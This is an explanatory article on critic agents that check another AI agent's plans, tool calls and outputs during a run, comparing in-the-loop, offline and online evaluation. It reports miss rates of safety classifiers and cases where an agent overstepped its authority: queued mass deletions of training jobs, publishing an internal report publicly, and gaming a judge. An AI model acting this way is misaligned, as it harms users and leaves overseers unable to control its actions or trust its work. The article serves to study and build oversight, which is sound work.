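# Check tools: critic agents that review another agent's work while it runs

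## What a check tool is

A check tool is an AI agent that reviews another agent's work while that work is under way. The acting agent does the task, such as booking a flight, editing code or drafting a reply. The critic, a second model or agent, reads a plan, a proposed action or a draft answer and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. To count as a check tool, the critic must return its verdict before the action takes effect or the answer reaches the user, so that the acting agent can still change course. In *Building Reliable Agents*, a talk from the agent-software company LangChain, the speaker classifies such checks as in-the-loop evaluation, separate from tests before release and from scoring after the agent has answered.

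### The loop an agent runs in

A language model on its own only takes in a prompt and returns text that continues it. An agent is a language model wrapped in an ordinary program, called the harness, which acts on what the model writes. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to whatever carries them out.

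*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. In one example, the model calls the tool `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. The harness, not the model, runs the command. It then appends the output to the prompt, with an identifier that links it to the tool call, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

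Agents often write out some reasoning before each call. *ReAct* (2022) presented this mix of reasoning and acting as a general method and tested it on question answering with a model that could query Wikipedia. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run is called the agent's trajectory.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short trajectory in which a user asks the model to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests and reports success. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls.

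The harness receives every tool call before the call runs, so it can hold one back. Anthropic's software lets developers install hooks, pieces of code that intercept, change or block a call at this point. If the harness denies a call, the model gets the rejection as the tool's result, which is added to its prompt as text. Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries another approach or says that it could not proceed.

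### An agent behind a tool call

Anthropic describes the interface for a tool call as a name and an input going in and a string coming out. The tool in this loop can therefore be a simple program, such as a weather service, or a second agent with its own loop.

An agent that another agent calls in this way is a sub-agent. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes the usual arrangement, in which the sub-agent starts with its own instructions and tools but none of the parent's conversation. The parent passes along only the text of its request. The sub-agent may read dozens of files, but it returns only its final message. One of the examples is a code reviewer instructed to look for security holes and performance problems, using tools that can read and search files but cannot change them.

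That code reviewer is a critic, but it is also a check tool only if the parent agent waits for its report. By default, Anthropic's software runs sub-agents in the background and delivers their reports in a later turn, and the parent waits only when its next action needs the report. If the parent releases the code before the report arrives, the review may still be useful, but it is too late to check the release.

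Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* describes a closer match. The running model can consult a second model, which must be at least as capable, before it commits to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, or before it declares the task done. The advisor receives the entire conversation, including every tool call and result, and returns guidance. The feature is still experimental, and it is broader than a check tool because much of its purpose is to help with planning. But the documentation also suggests pairing Claude Opus with a second Opus for high-stakes tasks where an independent check matters more than cost.

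### A booking, message by message

This example is based on an airline case in *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a study from Apple. The acting agent, running on GPT-4o, handled customer requests under a written company policy that required it to check seat availability before any booking. It tried to book without checking. The mistake and the critic's objection come from the study. The customer, the flight number and everything after the objection are invented for illustration, and follow the review loop that the study describes.

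A customer asks for a seat on flight 212 on Friday. The harness adds her message to the acting agent's prompt, which already holds the airline's policy and the descriptions of two tools, `check_availability` and `book_flight`. The acting agent returns a tool call:

`book_flight(flight="212", date="2026-10-16")`

With no check in place, the harness would execute this at once, whether or not the flight had a seat left.

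With the check in place, the harness treats the call as provisional. It sends the critic the conversation so far, the policy, the tool documentation and the proposed call. The critic has no result to look at, because nothing has run yet. It returns a short structured verdict with three fields:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "The policy requires a seat check before booking. The conversation contains no call to check_availability.",
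  "message": "Response violates state precondition: seat availability must be checked.",
  "error": true
}
```

The `error` field is the part an ordinary program can act on. Because its value is `true`, the harness does not run the booking and instead passes the criticism to the acting agent as a system message. Bolin explains that OpenAI's interface gives system messages the most weight, above anything the user writes.

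The acting agent now has the objection in its prompt and returns a different call, `check_availability(flight="212", date="2026-10-16")`. The harness sends this call to the critic too. The critic finds nothing wrong and sets `error` to false, so the harness runs the call and appends the result, four seats left, to the acting agent's prompt.

The acting agent then proposes `book_flight` again with the same inputs, and the critic approves it because the conversation now includes the seat check. The critic needs to see the conversation as well as the call, since it couldn't distinguish the two proposals from the call alone.

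The harness makes the booking, the acting agent writes a confirmation, and the customer never learns that the first attempt failed. If the two agents had kept disagreeing, the harness would eventually have ended the review. Ta and colleagues capped reviews at two or five rounds, depending on the configuration.

### Rereading, fixed programs and human approval

An acting agent can reread its own work, which is simpler than adding a second agent, but it does so in the same context, with the same reasoning still in its prompt. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* separates a session that keeps checking its own work, for instance by running tests, from a verifier sub-agent that does the final check in a fresh context window.

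The boundary between a critic's review and an agent rereading its own work is blurry. A critic can be the same model as the acting agent, as when one instance of Opus advises another. That advisor also receives the full conversation, so the only clear separation left is that the review happens in a separate call. It seems best to treat independence as a matter of degree. The more a critic shares the acting agent's model, context and instructions, the closer its review is to rereading, and if it shares all three, the two are hardly distinguishable.

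A fixed program can also return a verdict during the run. A linter scans code for known kinds of faults without running it, and a test suite runs the code and compares the results with those the programmer expected. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) lists both among the deterministic signals that its coding agent already observes. *Building Reliable Agents* describes checks written in code as cheap and fast, but says they often miss what a developer wants to catch, especially when the output is natural language.

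A fixed program would handle the airline example better than a critic. A few lines in a hook could refuse every `book_flight` call that has no earlier `check_availability` call for the same flight. The hook would cost almost nothing to run and would never miss a violation. A critic is worth paying for when parts of the policy haven't been turned into code, or can't be. If the policy lets the agent waive a fee "in cases of genuine hardship", something has to read the customer's story and judge it.

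A human approval step involves almost the same messages as a check tool. Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but must request approval for anything that crosses the boundary. With the setting described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the harness sends that request to a separate reviewer agent instead of stopping for a person. The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale. If it denies the request, the main agent is instructed to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user. OpenAI describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

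A critic's approval may look much the same to the acting agent as a person's, but it shows only that a model found no fault in the text it received. A person can know facts that aren't in the conversation, change her mind about what she asked for, and be held responsible for the outcome.

### From self-criticism to a separate critic

The idea started out as rereading. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, with a different prompt for each job. Write $M$ for the model, $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for the draft after $t$ revisions, and $\|$ for joining texts together. Each round then has two steps:

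$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$ are the prompts for criticising and revising. The reviser receives all earlier drafts and criticisms so it can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a stop signal.

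This worked well for some tasks on the models of the time. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. Specific feedback also helped more than generic feedback. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

The method barely helped on mathematics. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the criticism step, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gains grew to 5% or more. A good part of the difficulty was therefore in noticing errors.

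*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies self-criticism to agents that act over many steps. Its design has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score and the trajectory into a written lesson. The actor gets the lesson in its prompt on the next attempt.

They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text form, with GPT-3 as the model. A common failure was that the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. The evaluator could be as simple as a rule that ended an attempt after 30 actions, or after the agent had repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles. With the lessons, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials.

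This approach relies on the environment resetting between attempts, which is possible in a simulated kitchen but not after an airline has sold a seat. Ta and colleagues give the example of an assistant that deletes an alarm when it should have updated it. To recover, the assistant would need a record of the earlier state, and keeping such records becomes impractical in a complex environment. They instead have a separate reviewer criticize an action before the agent takes it.

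Shinn and colleagues cite earlier work by Paul and colleagues, who trained separate critic models to comment on intermediate steps of reasoning. By 2026 the arrangement had reached commercial products. In April, Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced developers to the advisor tool, which lets a cheaper model do the work and consult Opus on decisions it cannot reasonably solve.

There are three reasons to expect a separate critic to catch what the author missed. If it starts from a fresh context, it does not inherit the assumptions behind the work, which is the advantage Anthropic claims for the verifier sub-agent. It also has only one job, and if it is a different model, it may have different blind spots.

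## How a check during the run differs from evaluation before or after it

The division of agent evaluation into offline, online and in-the-loop comes from *LangChain Interrupt 2025 Agent Evaluations* (Chase, 2025), a talk also circulated as *Building Reliable Agents*. Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, gave it at the company's own conference in May 2025.

In an offline evaluation, a developer runs the agent on a fixed dataset before release and scores the results, often to compare two models or two prompts. In an online evaluation, the developer scores how the agent handled a sample of real users' requests. In-the-loop evaluation happens while the agent is still working, and the result goes back to the agent so it can correct itself. Chase's example was Replit, a company that checks its coding agent's work by running code against it or trying the result in a browser. He said in-the-loop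 evaluation takes more time and money. He mostly saw developers use it where they could tolerate very few mistakes or where delay didn't matter, and he thought long-running agents were a good reason to start using it.

Developers have not settled on a term for checks made during a run. LangChain's documentation lists only offline and online evaluation, and many developers call these checks "guardrails" instead. AI Evals FAQ's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* defines a guardrail as a check directly in the path between request and response. It says an evaluator typically runs after the response and measures things that simple rules can't, such as factual correctness. A check tool combines the position of a guardrail with the kind of judgment an evaluator makes.

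### The three kinds side by side

Langfuse's *AI agent evaluation*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, compares offline with online evaluation on timing, data and cost. With the in-the-loop kind added, and a few more rows, the comparison looks like this:

| | Offline | Online | In-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before a change ships | After the agent has acted or answered | Before an action takes effect or an answer reaches the user |
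| Source of tasks | A fixed dataset | Real requests | Real requests |
| Correct answer to compare with | Often | No | No |
| Coverage | Every case in the dataset, no live runs | Usually a sample of live runs | Every live run, or every action that a rule selects |
| Who receives the result | The developer | The developer | The acting agent, or the harness that blocks it |
| Delay for the user | None | None | However long the critic takes, at every check |
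| Cost of a false alarm | A good version looks worse than it is | Someone reads a record with nothing wrong in it | A good action stops, and the agent retries or makes a right answer wrong |

Online evaluation happens after the user has received an answer, even though LangChain describes it as working in near real time. LangChain says that it can reveal a problem before it affects large numbers of users, which is useful to those who come later.

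### The faulty booking, three times over

The developer of the airline agent that tried to book a seat without checking availability could test it against a simulated airline, using 100 customer requests, each paired with the tool calls that a correct agent would make. If the agent calls `book_flight` on one request without first calling `check_availability`, an evaluator compares this with the expected calls, and the score drops from 92 to 91. No customer has lost anything, and the developer can rewrite the instructions and run the set again. Langfuse describes how to build such a test into the release process to block any change that pushes the score below a threshold. The test only catches the fault if someone thought to include a request that provokes it.

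Suppose an airline's booking agent goes into service with an undetected fault that lets it sell seats on full flights. Developers commonly score only part of their traffic, and LangChain recommends sampling rates to control the cost. If the developer samples one record in ten and the evaluator never misses a fault, the first faulty booking to be flagged will be, on average, the tenth. The developer then fixes the agent and adds the record to the dataset as a permanent test, but the airline must still sort out the bookings of ten customers.

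A critic in the loop stops even the first faulty call from running, and the customer only waits a little longer for a valid booking. But the acting agent has not improved, so it is likely to propose the same bad call to the next customer, and the critic has to catch it again. The developer will not know about this recurring error unless the harness logs the critic's objections.

### Why irreversible actions favour a check beforehand

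An evaluator that runs after an action can find the same fault as a critic that runs before it, but it can only prompt a repair, not prevent the fault. How much this matters depends on how much work the repair takes and what harm it can't undo. If the agent spoils a file under version control (software that keeps earlier versions), one command restores the file and no harm remains. If the agent publishes a confidential report, the owner can delete the page but can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read it.

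Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed check that runs while the agent works. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, stands in for the person who would otherwise approve each action by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, skip the classifier. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and operations on files outside the project go to the classifier before they run.

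A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives examples from inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units that each run part of a larger system) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another example, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude's fallback was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer reading the logs the next morning would have easily recognised both mistakes, but too late to prevent them.

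The argument for checking during the run is weaker for text. A wrong answer can't do harm until someone reads it, and often does none until they rely on it. If a correction can reach the reader before then, checking afterwards may be good enough, and users whose answers need no correction don't have to wait for a check.

### What the check gives up

The main thing a check during the run usually lacks is a reference answer, the correct result that someone worked out in advance for a test case. A reference-based evaluator compares the agent's output with that answer, and Langfuse gives an exact string match as an example. A reference-free evaluator judges the output without one, as in Langfuse's example of a check on tone of voice. Reference answers exist only for tasks that somebody has already solved, so they are rarely available for a new request.

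The difference is easy to see in what each evaluator takes as input. Write $x$ for the task, $y$ for everything the agent did, and $y^*$ for the reference answer. At step $t$ of a run, write $h_t$ for the trajectory so far and $a_t$ for the action that the agent proposes next. Then the three kinds compute

$$e_{\text{offline}}(x, y, y^*), \qquad e_{\text{online}}(x, y), \qquad e_{\text{loop}}(x, h_t, a_t).$$

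Offline evaluation compares an agent's work with a reference answer, $y^*$. Online evaluation has no reference answer, but it can use the whole run. An in-the-loop check has no reference answer either, and it must judge an action before the action's result or any later step is available.

A "reference-free" critic can still compare the agent's work with other material. In the airline case it had a written policy and the conversation, which were enough to show that a step was missing. They would be less useful if the customer had asked for the cheapest way to change three connecting flights. An evaluator with a reference would only have to compare two itineraries, but a critic without one must work out a good part of the problem itself before it can say whether the agent got it right.

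Ta and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the acting agent and the reviewer on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of single tool-calling requests. The reviewer kept marking valid calls as incomplete because they had no results, although nothing had run yet. This led to redundant rounds of review in 23% of cases. An explicit instruction that a bare tool call counts as complete reduced this to 8%. An evaluator that reads finished records would not have had this problem.

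A check during the run also has little time. AI Evals FAQ gives guardrails a typical budget of a few milliseconds, which is too short for a language model. Its companion answer, *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, says that developers should "almost never" put a slow or non-deterministic model judge in the path of a request. The FAQ and Chase seem to have different applications in mind, which would explain why their advice appears to conflict. A few extra seconds on every reply would make a chatbot too slow, but nobody would notice them in an agent that works alone for an hour. The FAQ does allow that the trade-off may differ from case to case.

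The last drawback is that a check during the run, unlike an offline test, changes the behaviour it measures. When the acting agent revises its work after an objection, the finished trajectory reflects both agents. If 95% of bookings are now valid, the developer can't tell from that number whether the acting agent made few errors or the critic caught many. By logging the acting agent's first proposal at each step, before any criticism, the developer can recover its own error rate, at least up to and including the critic's first objection, because the steps after that are influenced by the critic.

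### Borderline cases

Delphina sells an agent that answers questions about a company's data. Delphina's *Critic Agent (Beta)* describes a critic that starts work once the agent has finished its response. The critic reads the question, the database query, the results and the answer, then adds a green, amber or red row under the answer. Red means a high probability that the core answer is wrong. The critic reviews every response instead of a sample, but it isn't a check tool because the user already has the answer and the agent doesn't get the verdict. The verdict may still be useful, for example if a manager sees a red row before she moves the budget. If she then asks the agent to fix the analysis, her request brings the criticism into the conversation one turn late.

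A filter that blocks without explaining why is borderline for a different reason. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes language-model judges that inspect each request and response passing through the company's gateway. When a judge blocks something, the calling program gets an error code and the name of the guardrail. This is in-the-loop evaluation because the verdict stops the output, but it gives an agent very little information for correcting its response. The message "Response blocked by output guardrail 'Hallucination'" doesn't identify which claim was at fault. The judges also receive only the text of the latest message, without earlier turns or tool calls, so they could not have caught the faulty booking.

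The same software has a log mode, in which the judge reads the same text at the same moment and records its verdict but blocks nothing. This mode differs from online evaluation only in timing. Databricks suggests using it to try out a guardrail before enforcing it. The logs give a fair idea of how often the judge would block something, but they can't show how an agent would have responded to the objection.

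A check that starts in time can still finish too late to stop an action. In OpenAI's software for building agents, guardrails on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. A developer can make the agent wait for the check instead, which OpenAI recommends when the cost or risk of starting is too high. An airline would want its agent to wait, for example, because a parallel check might trigger only after the agent had sold a seat.

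In these cases, whether an evaluation counts as offline, online or in-the-loop depends little on the evaluator itself. The terms describe how its judgement is used, so one evaluator can serve in all three. LangWatch's *Run an evaluator as a guardrail*, from another maker of monitoring software, documents a single setting that turns an ordinary evaluator into a gate. Arthur's *Guardrails, Evals, and Policies* makes the same point with a detector for prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model. The detector blocks attacks when it runs in the path of a request and counts them when it runs over past traffic.

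### The critic needs testing too

A critic is itself a model with a prompt, and it can be wrong. LangChain's *Recap of Interrupt 2025* (2025) acknowledges that model judges in general can be wrong, and presents a feature for calibrating them against human scores. The natural first step for a critic is to evaluate it offline. This evaluation can again use reference answers, because people have time to label past actions as ones the critic should or should not have stopped.

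Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier this way, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. One dataset held 10,000 real tool calls by employees, for measuring false alarms. Another held 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and a third held 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The classifier works in two stages, a quick yes-or-no filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags:

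| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic itself stresses the 17% figure, which is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. Its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%.

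Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate adds up over a long run. If false alarms are independent, a run of 100 such calls has at least one with probability $1 - 0.996^{100}$, or about 33%. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false alarm leads to only one retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. If each false alarm ended the session, about a third of these runs would fail unnecessarily. AI Evals FAQ notes that teams treat a guardrail's false alarms as production bugs. It also points out that misses may do more harm than needless blocks in medical advice but less in creative work, so no single error rate suits every critic.

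Anthropic took the 52 cases for the offline test of the in-loop check from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. Such a test is necessary, but it can't establish whether the acting agent does better with the critic than without it, because that also depends on what the agent does with the verdict.

### One judge as gate and as measure

A developer who uses the same judge to gate answers during the run and to score them afterwards learns almost nothing from the scores, because those answers have already passed that judge.

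Suppose the acting agent gets a share $q$ of its answers wrong. The judge misses a share $m$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $f$ of the right ones. Assume that the agent tries again after each rejection with the same odds, until the judge approves, and that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The share of wrong answers among those that reach users is then

$$\frac{qm}{qm + (1-q)(1-f)}.$$

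With $q = 20\%$, $m = 25\%$ and $f = 5\%$, this comes to 6.2%, so the gate raises the share of right answers from 80% to 93.8%. Without the gate, the judge would have passed 81% of the answers, close to the 80% that are actually right. With the gate, it passes 100%, because it has already approved every answer that reaches a user.

The score now stays at 100% whatever happens, even if the developer swaps in a much worse acting agent that gets half its answers wrong and the share of wrong answers reaching users rises from 6.2% to 20.8%. The remaining errors are exactly the ones this judge can't detect. Real judges are less consistent, so the score would probably fall slightly below 100%, but it would still come from a judge that misses the same errors. The problem gets worse if the acting agent learns to write answers that only look better to the judge, because $m$ then rises too.

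The developer needs a measure other than the reviewer's own verdicts. Ta and colleagues scored their agents with the benchmarks' tests. Production has no such tests, but people can grade a random sample of answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. Chase presented a tool for this blind grading, which also shows whether a judge drifts away from human opinion over time. The sample has to include answers the judge approved, because a team that reads only the flagged ones won't find the errors the judge missed. Sometimes the developer can measure real outcomes, such as how many of the airline's passengers turned up without a seat.

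Anthropic evaluated auto mode in a similar way. It had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, scoring each from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions where a person had approved the actions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is better than relying on the classifier's own count of its successes, because the grader assessed whole sessions using different questions. However, the evaluation still used one model to grade another's work, covered only sessions selected by an earlier filter, and did not randomly assign users to the two modes.

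## Where the check is placed and who calls it

In the airline example, the critic read each tool call just before the harness ran it. The developer could instead have had the critic review the agent's plan, the result of a step, or the finished answer. The developer must also decide whether the acting agent, a rule in the harness, or a coordinating agent triggers the critic.

### Four places in a run

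In a harder airline request, a customer wants to move her flight home from Sunday to Saturday. The agent could make several errors, each of which first becomes visible at a different point. It could plan to cancel the Sunday seat before it has found a Saturday one. It could put the wrong date in the booking call. It could fail to notice that its search returned flights from the wrong airport. Or it could make the change correctly but tell her it was free when it cost $40.

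| Placement | What the critic receives | What can still change | Errors it can catch | What it can't see yet, or sees too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, before work starts | The request and the proposed steps | Everything | A misread request, a missing step, a harmful order of steps | Facts the agent hasn't discovered and mistakes it hasn't made |
| Tool call, before it runs | The proposed call and the run so far | This call and all later ones | A wrong input, a skipped precondition, an action the user didn't authorise | The call's own result, and damage from earlier calls |
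| Result, after a step | The call, its result and sometimes the agent's reading of it | How the agent uses the result | Irrelevant, empty or corrupted results | Side effects of the step |
| Finished output | The request and the whole answer or change | The output, if the agent redoes the work | False claims about the run, parts that don't fit together | Actions that took effect along the way |

### Checking the plan

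A plan is easy to change because the agent has not acted on it yet. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a check at this stage in Jules, the company's coding agent. Before Jules executes any code, a second agent criticises and refines every plan that doesn't need a person's approval.

Google reports that the Planning Critic cut Jules's task failure rate by 9.5% and slightly increased planning time. The announcement gives no baseline, number of tasks or definition of failure, so it's hard to judge the size of the improvement. If Jules had been failing 20% of its tasks and the reduction is relative, it would now fail 18.1%, or succeed on about two more tasks per hundred. The Planning Critic also refines the plans, so part of the gain could come from a second attempt at planning. A fair test would compare the critic with letting Jules plan twice.

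A plan check's main weakness is that it comes so early. It could catch the risky cancellation, but not the flights from the wrong airport, because no search has run yet. A coding agent that hasn't opened the relevant files can write a sensible-looking plan based on a wrong guess about them, and a critic reading only the plan couldn't detect the error.

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, recommends that an agent first consult the advisor after a few exploratory reads but before it writes anything. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder that pushed agents to consult at their second turn correlated with a drop of 3 to 4 percentage points in task performance on workloads where they would otherwise have first consulted at turn seven or later. These are a vendor's internal tests, but it is plausible that an early consultation gives the advisor too little information and can displace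 a better one later.

### Checking each tool call

A check on the proposed call is the last chance to prevent a side effect, and Ta and colleagues put their reviewer there. It would catch the wrong date in the booking call, but it might be too late to stop the bad plan. The customer asked to give up her Sunday seat, so a call that cancels it can look reasonable by itself. If the critic objects only when the agent tries to book a full Saturday flight, the agent will already have cancelled the Sunday seat.

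Agents make many calls, so developers often send only some for review. In Codex, the reviewer agent reads only requests that would otherwise wait for a person. According to OpenAI, these include shell commands that ask for wider permissions, network requests that the sandbox blocked, edits outside the permitted folders, calls to certain app tools and browser visits to new sites. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox with narrow rules, such as one that permits `cargo test`, and to avoid broad ones that permit any command starting with `python`.

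Checks on tool calls can also have gaps that are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checks that a developer attaches to a tool to run on every call. They work for functions the developer has written, but not for OpenAI's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer or applying patches. Similarly, a Claude Code hook that matches the file-editing tools won't fire when the agent changes a file through a shell command, so Anthropic suggests adding a scan of all the files at the end of each turn.

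### Checking the result of a step

After a search, a critic can judge something that didn't exist before the call. Alam, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Critic-R*, put a critic at this point in agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. Each search goes as follows:

1. The acting agent writes a query, and a retriever (the program that finds documents) returns the best matches.
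2. The harness shows these documents to the agent provisionally. The agent writes its next piece of reasoning, which often reveals whether it found what it needed.
3. The critic reads the original question, the query, the documents and this reasoning. It answers yes or no, with a reason.
4. If the answer is no, the critic rewrites the query and the instruction to the retriever, and the search runs again. The experiments allowed at most two refinements.
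5. The harness adds only the final documents to the agent's history, even if the critic is still dissatisfied when the refinements run out.

The acting agent never reads the criticism, and the failed searches don't clutter its prompt.

The acting agents were three sizes of Search-R1, a model trained to search, and the critics were general models from the Qwen2.5 family. All of them are small or dated by the standards of late 2026. The benchmarks contained questions that need facts from several documents. The average share of exactly correct answers was:

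| Acting agent | No critic | 14B critic | 32B critic | 72B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 14B | 34.7% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 39.0% |
| Search-R1, 7B | 29.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 31.9% |
| Search-R1, 3B | 20.7% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 23.2% |

The B stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of model size. Every critic helped, including one no larger than the acting agent, and the largest critic was not always the best.

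The averages make the method look slightly better than it is. With the 72B critic, more than half of the largest agent's gain came from Bamboogle, one of the four benchmarks, where its score rose from 35.2% to 44.8%. It gained between two and three points on each of the other three. The retriever also returned only one document per search in these runs. When Alam and colleagues let it return three, the same agent scored 40.0% without a critic, so retrieving more documents may provide some of the critic's gain.

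The critic's verdicts were also used to train a better retriever. With that retriever and no critic, the largest agent scored 37.9%, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from the 72B critic. With both the retriever and the critic, it scored 39.6%.

This critic relies on the acting agent to notice when a search has failed. If the airline agent reads flights from the wrong airport and writes that it has found what it needs, the critic gets that comment along with the bad results. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models may not accurately describe what is missing, which would make the verdicts worse. They tested the method only on a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

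Critic-R also has the advantage that a bad search does no harm, since the harness can throw the results away and try again. A bad booking can do harm, and Anthropic warns that a hook that runs after a tool call can't undo the call. A check after the call can still stop an error from spreading. For example, OpenAI's software can replace a tool's output with a rejection message, which would keep a leaked password out of the agent's prompt.

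### Checking the finished output

Google gave Jules a critic for finished work before it added one for plans. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes the first version, which reads the complete patch (the proposed code changes) and its description, and judges them in a single pass. The critic flags problems but leaves the fixes to Jules. It can review the revised patch again until it finds no further issues, and the user receives the code only after that.

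A critic that reads everything at once can find faults that no single step reveals. The announcement gives the example of a change to a function's definition that fails to handle all its parameters. Each edit might look fine until the critic compares it with the others. The announcement also includes a patch that passes every test but fails on other inputs, and a correct algorithm that is needlessly slow. Korevec and colleagues don't report how often the critic finds such faults.

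This late placement suits code because a patch is only a proposal until someone accepts it. In the airline case, a check on the final message could correct the claim that the change was free, but it couldn't restore a cancelled seat. Even for code, a late check can waste time. If Jules misunderstood the task at the start, the critic may reject an hour of work that a plan check would have prevented. Korevec and colleagues hoped that later versions of the critic would run after subtasks or before planning, and the Planning Critic followed about five months later.

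### When the acting agent calls the critic

The simplest way to let an agent ask for criticism is to add the critic to its list of tools:

```
history = [task]
loop:
    step = acting_model(history, tools + [ask_critic])
    if step is a final answer:
        return step                  # possibly without any review
    if step calls ask_critic:
        result = critic(history)
    else:
        result = run(step)
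    history = history + [step, result]
```

The critic runs only if the acting model chooses the branch that contains it. It can do so at any of the four placements.

The acting model decides when to call Anthropic's advisor, but it can't choose what the advisor reads, because the call's input is always empty and the server supplies the transcript. The acting model's output pauses while the advisor works, and the model then resumes with the advice in its prompt. If the advisor is overloaded or takes too long, the acting model gets an error message and continues without advice.

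Developers using the API can limit the number of consultations per request and, with most models, force one on a particular request. Claude Code has no setting for either, so users who want more or fewer consultations have to say so in the instructions.

### When the harness calls the critic

A harness can take the choice away from the acting agent:

```
history = [task]
loop:
    step = acting_model(history, tools)
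    if rule_applies(step):           # e.g. any booking, any final answer
        verdict = critic(history, step)
        if verdict.error:
            history = history + [step, verdict.message]
            continue                 # the step does not take effect
    if step is a final answer:
        return step
    history = history + [step, run(step)]
```

With both Jules critics and Critic-R, the acting model has no tool for calling the critic and doesn't need to know that one exists. Critic-R's harness sends every search to the critic. In Codex, the agent does ask for approval, but it can't skip the request because the sandbox would stop the action.

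In Claude Code, a developer can build this loop with hooks that fire before a tool call, after one, or when the agent tries to stop. The hook can ask a model a question in a single call, with a default limit of 30 seconds. It can also start a sub-agent that reads files and runs commands before it decides, with a default limit of 60 seconds and a maximum of 50 turns of tool use. Anthropic recommends the single call when the hook's input contains enough to decide, and the sub-agent when the critic must look at the code. The sub-agent version is still experimental, and Anthropic prefers ordinary scripts for production work.

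The pseudocode leaves out the limit on repeated objections. Claude Code ends the turn after a hook has blocked eight attempts in a row by the agent to stop, with no tool call in between, unless the developer raises the limit.

A developer also has to decide what happens if the critic doesn't answer. When a script or web service behind a Claude Code hook fails, the action usually goes ahead without review unless the developer has set failures to block it. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that the harness instead refuse the action if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable.

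### When a coordinating agent calls the critic

In some systems, one agent divides a job among several others and can send one agent's work to another for review, so the agent that did the work no longer decides whether it needs checking. In Claude Code, the main agent chooses a reviewer by reading a short description of each available sub-agent. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a user can also ask for a reviewer by name. Anthropic suggests putting a phrase such as "use proactively" in a sub-agent's description to encourage delegation.

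A check that a coordinator calls is still optional, because the coordinator can misjudge the work as easily as its author can. The coordinator also may not wait for the check's report, because in an interactive Claude Code session the main agent can do so only if the user changes a setting.

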